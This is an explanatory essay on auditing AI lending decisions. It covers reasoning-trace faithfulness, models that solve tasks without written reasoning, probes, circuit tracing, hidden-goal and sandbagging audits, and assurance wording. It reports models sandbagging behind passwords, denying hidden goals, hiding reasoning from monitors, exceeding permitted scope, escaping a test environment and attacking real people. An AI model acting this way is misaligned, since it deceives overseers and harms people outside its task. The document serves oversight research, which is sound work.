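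In one smaller experiment, asking DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary increased the average number of steps from 12.3 to 17.6, but necessity rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. The bank therefore probably can't get a more dependable trace by asking for one. Another smaller experiment tested three models that had scored low elsewhere. Their necessity was 3% to 18% on reviews with a single clear cue, but 28% to 35% on reviews with conflicting evidence, such as "terrible acting but beautiful story". Traces may therefore be more useful for borderline loan applications than for clear-cut ones.

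Dependence can also be high and coverage low within one family of models. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged only 39% of hints in the Anthropic study, while two smaller versions of it had necessity above 90% on maths.

### Answers without any writing

A third approach is to stop the model from writing any steps and test which tasks it can still solve. If it can solve a task this way, it may not have needed its trace on similar tasks.

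*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which GPT-6 Astra, with no written working, solved maths problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models solved only problems estimated to take such a student about 6 minutes or less, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

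A separate measurement from September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, used 37 sets of tasks from an earlier study, *Think Fast* (2026). A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model gets right half the time. Without a written chain of thought, GPT-5.5's was 3 minutes, and GPT-6 Astra's is probably 15 to 40 minutes. *Think Fast* had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

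The September estimate is rough because GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the task sets, leaving too few failures to show where its ability runs out. The curve fitted to the short-answer tasks alone gave a horizon of two and a half hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of much longer tasks and assumed that the model would fail them all, which reduced the estimate to 19 minutes. That assumption seems reasonable, but the estimate depends heavily on it. The model's performance was also uneven. Without writing, it solved 31% of the sudoku puzzles and 89% of a set of graduate-level science questions.

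The same researchers found that text can improve a model's answers even when it describes no reasoning. When they padded the prompt with the numbers from 1 to 500, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on competition maths rose from 77% to about 89%. Better answers with a trace therefore do not prove that the model used the reasoning stated in the trace.

A person can calculate a debt ratio and compare it with a limit in about a minute. A model like GPT-6 Astra could presumably do the same, and also weigh a postcode, before writing its first word. This doesn't prove that it did so in any particular case, because a model that can decide without written reasoning may still use it.

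### Traces that follow instructions

If a model can control how it writes its reasoning trace, the trace is weaker evidence of what produced the answer. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported a test of this ability with over 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs an ordinary problem with an instruction about the trace, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The score is the share of traces that follow the instruction.

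Scores across 13 models ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports that the models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, which came last. Models often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. OpenAI found the low scores reassuring, but said it did not know what caused them or whether they would last.

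In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra complied with instructions about its reasoning in 60.9% of traces between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. Long traces are harder to control, so the best comparison is with earlier models at the same length. GPT-5.6 Sol complied in 16.1% of traces and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. In one example, GPT-6 Astra was instructed to think about anything except the question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered the question correctly.

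OpenAI hasn't found the cause. In the March study, further training with reinforcement learning cut one open model's score by more than a factor of ten, whereas GPT-6 Astra's score rose during such training, along with its ability to solve problems without a trace. The trend doesn't seem to have reversed since. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's November report on the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, describes the model's traces as less dependable for monitoring in some tests.

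These scores measure obedience to explicit instructions, as do AISI's tests of whether models can leave specified content out of a trace. 凤凰网 notes that AISI gives no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use. Recent models did better than earlier ones, but they still struggled to keep the content out of traces tens of thousands of words long.

Explicit instructions alone can make a reasoning trace misleading to an auditor. The bank's prompt might tell the model to discuss only income, debts and credit history in its reasoning. A model that complied would not mention postcodes in its trace, whether or not the postcode affected its recommendation. An auditor who receives the traces therefore also needs the full prompts.

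### When traces are informative

Traces can still be useful evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and elsewhere, argues that they offer a rare chance to notice an AI system's intent to misbehave. It also warns that monitoring traces misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may not last. Young cites a related argument that a trace can be useful without exactly matching the model's computation, as long as it correlates with the behaviour someone wants to detect.

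Experiments support that weaker standard. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a second model that reads traces detects more than one that sees only actions, and that longer traces are usually more informative. Similarly, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's traces revealed less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, mainly because they were shorter and more often empty. When OpenAI compared traces of the same length, the gap largely closed in several tests but not in two others.

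The likely reason is that the trace serves as working memory on a hard task. Suppose the bank's model has to reconcile two years of a company's bank statements with its tax returns. It can't hold every subtotal at once, so it has to write them down, and an auditor can then check them. OpenAI found no sign that GPT-6 Astra can conceal reasoning that a task requires it to write. But if the model refuses a loan over a simple ratio, it may not need to write out its reasoning, so the trace may not show it.

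Traces have also exposed real misconduct. Fast Company Middle East reported that after OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face, investigators reconstructed much of the incident from the agents' messages and traces. In a personal comment in May 2026, Taylor, who works at AISI, wrote that AI systems that deliberately do bad things can usually be caught, for instance by reading their traces. By December, Taylor and colleagues had reported that many of the properties this depends on had weakened, some faster than they had expected.

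Seeing a model's reasoning traces doesn't always help a reviewer, either. In one AISI simulation described by Exame, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full traces. OpenAI has published neither the number of records nor an explanation, so this may not generalise. The reviewer may have dropped correct suspicions after reading a plausible rationale, and a human auditor could make the same mistake.

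### Silence in a trace

Traces are much better evidence of what a model considered than of what it ignored. If the log is sound and the loan trace contains the sentence "this postcode has a high default rate", the bank can't plausibly claim that the model never considered the postcode. In AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra on simulated security tasks, the traces in one subset of runs always included some reasoning about whether an action was within the permitted scope, but the model often exceeded that scope anyway. Those traces show that the model considered the question, even though its reasoning did not determine what it did.

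A reasoning trace that doesn't mention a factor can't prove that the model ignored it, just as a log can't prove its own completeness. For example, the model could write exactly the same trace about a person's debts whether it ignored their postcode or the postcode changed the decision.

A trace that doesn't mention the postcode can still be evidence that the postcode didn't influence the refusal. Suppose the postcode influenced 100 of the bank's 1,000 refusals, and the traces mention it in 60% of those cases and in no others. Of the 940 traces that don't mention it, 40 come from refusals it influenced, so the probability of influence for those applicants is 4.3% rather than 10%. If the traces mention it in only 25% of the influenced cases, the probability falls only to 7.7%. An auditor doesn't know the true rate for postcodes, and the rate for planted hints is an unreliable substitute.

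A factor's absence from the trace is stronger evidence that the model didn't use it if the model could only have used it by writing about it. If the trace doesn't contain an elaborate calculation that the model can't do any other way, the model probably didn't do it. But that inference depends on what the particular model can do without writing. For OpenAI's models, the estimates rose in a few months from tasks that would take a person about 3 minutes to tasks that would take between 15 and 40. A bank that replaced its model would have to measure this again before giving a factor's absence the same weight.

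## Claims about a model's internal states

A model may use an applicant's postcode even if its trace never mentions it, so an auditor may want to examine the numbers the model computes. Suppose an applicant's documents contain clues to their ethnic group. The bank might deny that its model represented the group, meaning that the model's internal activity carried that information. Or it might concede this but claim that the model didn't rely on the information, meaning that the recommendation would have been the same without it. The bank might also deny that the model believed members of the group default more often, or that the model aimed to exclude them.

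Claims about what a model represents or relies on concern numbers and their effects. Claims about what it believes or wants also require a view of what it takes for a model to believe or want anything. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) take the practical view, in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, that a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by assuming it does.

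### Reading activations

Researchers call the numbers inside a running model its activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one property from these numbers. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report some of the best recent results in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false. They count a model as believing something if the conversation clearly establishes it, if the model says it when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, or if the model could only have done well in training by learning it. They trained the probes on about 153,000 labelled conversations, in which the false statements mostly contradicted something earlier in the text. They then tested the probes on eight models that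 researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it.

On five of the eight, the probes separated false denials from honest ones with an AUC of 90.4% to 99.7%. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 50% is guessing.) On the other three, the AUC was 83%, 81% and 63%. A much simpler method did about as well, with a median AUC of 91.3% against 90.8% for the probe. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible replies.

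In the best result, the probe caught 94% of that model's lies at one threshold and wrongly flagged 2% of its honest denials. If 10 of 1,000 denials were lies, it would flag about 9 of them along with 20 honest ones, so most of its flags would be wrong. The model promoted a fictional cloud provider only to users whom its instructions described as enterprise customers. When a free-tier user asked about the goal, the probe flagged 2% of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts for free users "believes" it has no such goal. That may be right, but an auditor who tested only the free tier would have found almost no sign of the goal.

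A probe can show that information is present in a model's activations without showing that the model used it. For example, a probe might detect the applicant's group even if the model's recommendations never depend on it. To test whether they do, someone has to change the activations and see whether the recommendations change.

### Changing activations

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested three small open models on a set of two-step questions. One question leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and from Simba to the answer, Scar. Yavuz ran the model on the first step alone, where the answer is Simba, then copied the values of 12 selected neurons from that run into the run on the full question. Across the three models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Copying 12 random neurons never had this effect.

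This is good causal evidence, but it doesn't identify a unique cause. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In one model, four neurons were enough to change the answer from Scar to Simba. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preferred answer. Two auditors could therefore name entirely different neurons and both truthfully report that theirs were sufficient.

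Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how the choice of intervention can mislead. On questions about capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing their values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The preference depended on some signal from those neurons, but there was no sign that the signal contained anything about the particular question. An auditor who saw loan recommendations change after setting a group of neurons to zero could similarly conclude, wrongly, that those neurons encode the applicant's postcode.

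### Tracing the steps

Circuit tracing aims to map the route from a prompt to an answer. Anthropic's best-known study is by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a replacement model that imitates the original using 30 million "features", many of which correspond to recognisable concepts.
2. For one prompt, draw a graph of which features influenced which others and the answer. The graph includes error terms for whatever the replacement fails to reproduce.
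3. Remove the minor connections, then group and label the features that remain.
4. Change those features in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph included a step for Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. The method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes and say that even those capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

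Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tried translating activations into English in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum whose answer is 491, using a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. It reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool, and a circuit-tracing graph supported this. A bank might want this kind of evidence to find out whether its model used the debt ratio it received or one it calculated itself.

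The descriptions also contain false claims about the prompt at a substantial rate, so the researchers read them for recurring themes and check important findings by other methods. Editing a description to change a rhyme the model was planning worked about half the time. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that models trained to answer questions about another model's activations can develop blind spots for particular concepts after further training.

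### Asking the model

The bank could also ask its model whether it considered the postcode. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for treating such an answer as introspection. The answer must be accurate. It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different answer. The model must not have inferred the state by reading its own output. The model must also have registered the state internally before reporting it, a condition Lindsey tests only indirectly.

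Lindsey tested for introspection by adding the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's activations and asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey writes that failures "remain the norm" and that models may invent the details they add to a correct report.

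*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) followed this up on open models. One version of Gemma 3 detected 10.8% of injected concepts and raised no false alarms. After the researchers removed an internal pattern associated with refusing requests, its detection rate rose to 63.8% and its false alarm rate to 7.3%. Even then, it both detected and correctly named the concept only 24.1% of the time. Before its final stages of training, the same model reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. The reliability of a self-report therefore depends a lot on how a developer trained the model to talk about itself.

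In both studies, the researchers knew the right answer because they had injected the concept. If the bank's model outputs a statement that it ignored the postcode, there is no known right answer to compare that statement with.

### Searching for a planted property

Researchers can also train a property into a model and then ask auditors to find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases in the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of four teams of auditors uncovered the objective. The team that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data.

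Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave an AI auditor a similar task. The auditor could find the root cause without seeing the training data when it had English descriptions of the model's activations. An older tool that breaks activations into features didn't reliably help.

Success at finding planted behaviours varies widely across a larger set of models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviours in 56 models and gave an AI investigator ten guesses about each model. The investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which generated many varied prompts and had no access to activations. Tools that used the model's internals did worse than this tool, and one meant to make the model more honest lowered success to 22.3%. The best tool reached 86.6% on one group of models that had learned the behaviour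 from documents describing it, but it helped much less with models that had learned from examples of it.

The UK's AISI ran a harder test, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They missed one of the sandbaggers and wrongly labeled all three normal models as sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, slightly below the average of two and a half expected from random guessing.

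Probes detected deception in one sandbagging model, but harmless behaviors the first team had planted, such as double negatives, also triggered them. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbagging models' full performance. It sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

### From planted properties to natural ones

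The researchers in these tests know how they trained the model, but they can't tell from that alone what internal state the training produced. Smith and colleagues contrast an opossum that plays dead by instinct with a poker player who bluffs to change an opponent's mind. A model trained to deny a goal could resemble either.

In one of their examples, other researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications using data that rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned to get around the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries for some people. Its behaviour is consistent with both explanations, and the applicants are harmed in either case.

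Checking that a planted belief exists is also circular, because showing that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection, as Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?*. A test set built this way contains only beliefs that some existing method can find. The researchers examined seven existing families of models with planted secrets and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. They therefore built 13 models whose reasoning traces stated the hidden belief. On these, two earlier detectors did no better than guessing, with balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.52, and a new probe scored 0.65. Reading the traces scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose traces revealed the belief.

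The 63% result from Hollinsworth and colleagues came from a model that had learned to do badly at maths questions in English and to deny it. The researchers argue that the probe was working, and that the model may not have believed it had this goal when they asked. The AUC rose to 93% once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. Their explanation is plausible, but if a poor score can mean that the label is wrong rather than the probe, the test can't establish how often the probe is wrong.

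Properties that arise naturally in a model may be easier or harder to find than planted ones. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that reasons its way to sandbagging might reveal this in its trace, or might actively resist the auditors. If the bank's model picked up a bias from twenty years of lending decisions, there would be no description of that bias to check an auditor's answer against.

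### Three premises

These results support an argument that nobody can currently attest to a model's reasoning in the way they can attest to a process:

1. An attestation needs criteria fixed in advance.
2. Criteria for a claim about reasoning need a known link between what an auditor measures and the state that the claim describes.
3. Nobody has established that link, and several accounts of a model's internals can fit the same behaviour.

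The first premise seems sound, since accountants need suitable criteria and a machine's Verifier needs Reference Values. The bank could try to meet this requirement by choosing its own criterion, such as a score below 0.2 on a named probe. Two auditors would then get the same result, but they could attest only to the score. Calling a low score "no bias" would raise the original problem again.

The second premise is too strong for some uses. A smoke alarm that usually sounds when there is a fire is useful even to someone who doesn't know how it works. Cooney and colleagues similarly distinguish the weak hope that lie detectors will help auditors alongside other tools from the strong hope that they will support statements such as "the model does not believe it has this goal, with at least 95% probability". A detector that merely correlates with trouble could fulfil the weak hope, but it would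 not be enough to support an attestation about a model's beliefs.

Linking a measurement to a belief might require only reliable error rates, not a complete theory of belief, but those rates are hard to get. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't directly observe when Opus 4.6 suspected that it was in a test, so they changed things that should affect its suspicion, for instance by making the test prompts more realistic. Their measure of suspicion generally moved in the expected direction. But they warn that a reading of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. In one test, the measure detected less suspicion than the model expressed in writing.

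The third premise has strong support in small networks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits that each reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and several algorithms that each matched its internal computation perfectly. For example, one loan model might refuse applicants whose debt payments exceed 43% of income, while another might refuse those with less than 57% of their income left after debt payments. The two always agree, so no set of test applications could reveal which rule a model uses.

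But interventions can rule out many accounts. If the model had still answered Austin after the swap from Texas to California, that would have counted strongly against the two-step account. The premise is therefore weaker for claims about reliance than for claims about belief or aims. To infer a belief from an action, an observer normally needs some idea of what the actor wants. Smith and colleagues note that it is safe to assume an animal feels hunger and fear, but that researchers still dispute what drives, if any, a language model has.

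Some precise claims about a model's internal states can be verified. For example, anyone with the weights can test the claim "On this prompt, copying these 12 values changed the answer from Scar to Simba" by repeating the experiment. In principle, a trusted execution environment could sign the result, because the altered run is still a computation on committed weights. The signature would cover the numbers, but not a label such as "the Simba neurons". Claims about a public scorecard's reasoning can also be verified, because its published rule is its reasoning.

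The argument therefore holds for claims about a model's beliefs and aims, and for broad claims about what it relied on, such as "the model weighed only relevant factors", but not for narrow claims that a specified change to the activations changed a specified output.

### How courts handle human intent

Courts infer what people intended from their conduct, words and circumstances, without examining their brains, so it may seem unfair to demand more of an AI auditor.

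US law on government decisions is a useful comparison because it limits how far courts may look into an official's mind. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Secretary of Agriculture had set the maximum rates that agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge. The trial court let the agents question him about how he had studied the record and consulted his staff. The Supreme Court said he should never have been questioned this way, because judges don't face such questioning about their own decisions and officials deserve the same respect. Courts therefore normally review the record and the stated reasons.

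There are exceptions. Under *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), a court may question officials who made no formal findings, but it needs a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour before questioning officials who did. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court examined how the government had decided to add a citizenship question to the census and concluded the stated reason seemed contrived.

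The *Morgan* rule protects officials out of respect for their role, not because their thoughts are unknowable, and its reasoning would not shield a language model from examination. It is still sensible for AI auditors to follow the same practice of starting with the record and investigating further when the evidence conflicts with the stated reason.

Intent is also easier to infer in people than in models. Judges and jurors know human motives from long experience, and they can compare what someone said with what they did. Smith and colleagues point out that a model that only converses has no actions apart from its words, though agents that use tools take actions that can be compared with what they say. People are more consistent than a model that pursues a goal when serving enterprise customers but seems to lack it when serving everyone else.

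A court's finding of intent also differs from an attestation, because a judge or jury reaches it under a legal standard of proof after hearing both sides, and the losing party can often appeal. Zhao and colleagues separate attestation from intent in their example of the unauthorised email. The missing grant shows that the email broke the policy, but the user may still have intended to send it. A court could likewise find that a bank's refusals broke the law without ruling on its model's intent.

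### Not now, or never

The three premises describe today's methods, which are improving quickly. Seven of the eight hidden-goal models in the October study by Hollinsworth and colleagues came from the June study by Cooney and colleagues. In June, no detector scored above 0.65 without the traces. By October, larger probes trained on far more data had an AUC above 90% on most of the shared or similar models. The two studies use different measures, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but in a separate sabotage test the probes were still improving when the researchers ran out of training data.

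Accountants might be able to attest to claims about a model's beliefs if researchers agreed on a definition of belief, built test cases whose correct answers were known without using the kind of detector being tested, and measured error rates in blind trials. An accountant could then use the published rates as part of the criteria. Someone would have to repeat the trials for each new model, and perhaps for each persona.

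*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers have begun to use simple probes in some products, but that more advanced methods aren't yet mature enough for broad safety-critical use. Progress could also reverse. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warns that future models may not have internal representations that people can interpret.

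A few questions may have no answer under any method. Smith and colleagues describe someone who realises at work that they left their keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether they believe it is on the bed, in a coat pocket, or on some flat surface. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether a model weighed an applicant's debts or their spare income.

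## How much assurance each kind of claim can carry

The gate's arithmetic can be verified with near certainty, while no current method can establish what the model believed about an applicant. Most claims about a decision system fall between these extremes, so an honest signer has to state how confident they are as well as what the attestation covers. Accountants have standard wording for expressing that confidence.

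### Three kinds of accountant's report

Suppose the bank asserts that from July to September its system approved no loan over the 43% limit. An accountant could report on this claim in three ways.

| Engagement | Work | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance (in the US, an examination) | Enough testing to make the risk of a wrong conclusion low | "In our opinion, the bank complied with the limit in all material respects." |
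| Limited assurance (a review) | Less testing, with more reliance on questions and comparisons | "Nothing came to our attention that causes us to believe that the bank did not comply in all material respects." |
| Agreed-upon procedures | Only the steps that the client agreed to | "We recalculated 300 ratios and found one approval above 43%." |

The IAASB's standard describes reasonable assurance as high but not absolute, and attaches no percentage to it. Limited assurance ranges from barely meaningful to just below reasonable assurance. Readers can take "nothing came to our attention" to mean that there are no problems, even when the accountant did little checking.

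The phrase "in all material respects" allows for errors too small to affect readers' decisions, so an accountant might give a clean opinion even though 3 of the 9,000 loans the bank approved were over the limit. Under the stricter verdicts of Zhao and colleagues, one such loan contradicts the claim that every decision met the policy.

Agreed-upon procedures suit many tests of AI models because the accountant reports findings and draws no conclusion. For example, an accountant could report that changing the postcode did not alter the model's recommendation in any of 2,000 test applications, without deciding whether the model is fair. The drawback is that readers have to work out for themselves what the result means.

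The AICPA is revising the US attestation standards, partly in response to demand for assurance on newer subjects such as digital assets and cybersecurity. In February, the AICPA (2026) expected to adopt the changes in 2027. They would apply to engagements beginning on or after 15 June 2029, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The proposals include no section on AI, so accountants would have to apply the general rules to a lending model.

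### Levels for AI developers

The accounting levels describe how sure the accountant is, but not how much the accountant had to take on trust from the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that address this for audits of the companies building the most advanced models. The AALs range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification.

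- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can mainly comment on one system's properties. The paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier developers.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risk across the whole company. The paper urges the leading developers to reach this level soon.
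- AAL-3 and AAL-4 take still less for granted. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say that neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in more auditing. The scale is still useful because it shows that no audit available today can rule out that a developer is deliberately deceiving its auditors.

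### A narrow proof and a broad opinion

A zero-knowledge proof that a committed model produced a particular assessment gives near-certainty about a narrow statement. Cryptographers usually aim to keep the chance that a false proof passes below about one in a trillion trillion, assuming the mathematics is sound and the software has no bugs. An accountant's opinion that the bank followed its lending policy all quarter covers far more, including overrides and gaps in the log, but it depends on the accountant's judgment.

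Proving one part of a broad claim may barely increase assurance in the whole claim. Suppose a claim about the bank's decisions depends on three independent things being true: the recorded incomes were right (95% likely), the log was complete (90%) and the approved model ran (99%). The probability that all three are true is 84.6%. A perfect proof that the approved model ran would raise this only to 85.5%, so the bank would do better to spend the money comparing its log with the mailing company's list.

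### What a clean sample supports

Claims about how often a system fails usually rest on a sample. If the system fails in a share p of all cases, the probability that n random cases contain no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a failure rate below p at confidence C, this probability must be no more than 1 − C, which gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases needed at 95% confidence |
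|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

The 95% describes the sampling method. If the true failure rate were 1% or more, a sample of 299 would contain no failures at most 5% of the time. If the auditor found one failure, the sample would have needed to be 473 to support the same 1% limit. Sampling is therefore practical for routine errors but not for rare disasters.

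The formula assumes that the auditor drew the cases at random from the population the claim covers, that the system stayed the same throughout, and that it treated the sampled cases like all the others. It also assumes that the auditor recognises every failure. If reviewers notice only 80% of the letters that break a rule about wording, the auditor needs 373 clean cases instead of 299.

### When the model suspects a test

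That last assumption is safe for a gate with fixed rules, but language models can often tell a test from real use. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes how some models then adjust their answers to look safer or less capable. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

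A model may consider that it is being tested without behaving differently as a result, but suppose an auditor can't rule out that it did. If the model raises the possibility in 96% of cases, a sample of 299 cases with no failures contains only about 12 in which it did not. Twelve cases without a failure support a failure rate below about 22%, whereas 299 would support one below 1%. To collect 299 cases in which the model did not mention a test, the auditor would need to run about 7,500. Even these might not be typical, and the model may have suspected a test without writing so.

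The same problem affects tests for hidden aims. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim. If such a model would fail the test 90% of the time, and a model without a hidden aim would always pass, then a pass lowers that chance to 1.1%. But if a model with a hidden aim would usually recognise the test and pass 80% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to 8.2%. Redwood Research suggests measuring how well models can evade such tests in order to decide how much to trust a clean result.

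Bad behaviour in a test remains strong evidence. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during a cybersecurity test, tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In re-creations of the incident, the model often reasoned invalidly that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

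A bank's auditor can avoid much of the problem by sampling decisions that the system has already made. The auditor picks the cases after the model has answered, so the model can't treat them differently from the rest. But this works only for questions that can be answered from real decisions. To find out what would have happened with a different postcode, the auditor has to construct new cases, and should make them look as much like ordinary applications as possible.

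### A review of a developer's risk report

AI companies' broadest claims concern the overall risk from their models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the risk of misalignment, in which its models pursue harmful aims that nobody intended. It breaks the argument into claims with graded wording, for example that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

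METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

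Neither of the accountants' standard conclusions would have conveyed this. "In our opinion, the risk is low" would have left out the doubts, and "nothing came to our attention" would have been false, because the reviewers did find problems. Stating the grounds for the conclusion was especially useful. If the risk was low because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the conclusion becomes less reliable as models become more capable. A conclusion based on well-tested safeguards might have stayed reliable for longer.

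Readers also need to know how the reviewers worked. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), had much better access and drew on extensive internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material, so that readers could allow for it.

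### Wording for each kind of claim

The table applies the same care to the claims a bank might make.

| Claim | Best available evidence | What the reader must trust | Strongest honest wording | Wording to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The source's signature and a closed, recorded input channel | The source's data and whoever records the channel | "The system received an income of 52,000, signed by the payroll company." | "We used accurate data." |
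| Policies and controls | Re-evaluation of the coded rule, and a history of the gate's settings | The recorded facts and the settings history | "On the recorded figures, version 12 required refusal, and the gate enforced it." | "The decision was correct." |
| Human approval | A grant on an independent server for this exact decision | The server, and the officer's control of the account | "The officer's account approved this refusal." | "An officer carefully reviewed the case." |
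| Completeness | A two-way match with an independent record | The second writer, and that no decision bypassed it | "Every refusal letter that the mailing company sent has a log entry." | "Our log is complete and tamper-proof." |
| Computation | Remote attestation, a zero-knowledge proof or a re-run | The hardware company, the proof software or the auditor | "This model produced this assessment from this prompt", or for a re-run, "The assessment fits this model." | "The model is verified." |
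| Explanation | Recalculation of a fixed rule, or many re-runs with one input changed | The choice of which changes to test | "With payments 87 lower, the application would have passed the gate." | "The model refused because of your debts." |
| Reasoning trace | The raw trace from whoever runs the model, and tests with planted hints | That party's log, and the method for classifying traces | "The model wrote this text before its answer." | "This is how the model decided." |
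| Internal states | Repeatable changes to the activations of a committed model | Any label that researchers give to those activations | "Changing these values changed the recommendation in 40 of 50 test cases." | "The model has no bias." |
| Failure rate | A clean random sample | That the system, and the cases it meets, stay the same | "We found no failures in 299 random cases, which supports a rate below 1% at 95% confidence." | "The system does not fail." |

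An accountant could probably give reasonable assurance on the honest wording for the first four rows if the records are good, though checking the computation may require a specialist's help. For traces, internal states and explanations of a complex model, agreed-upon procedures seem to fit better, because the accountant can report what a test found without drawing a conclusion about the model's reasoning. Limited assurance would not be possible for the wording in the last column either, because it requires suitable criteria just as reasonable assurance does.

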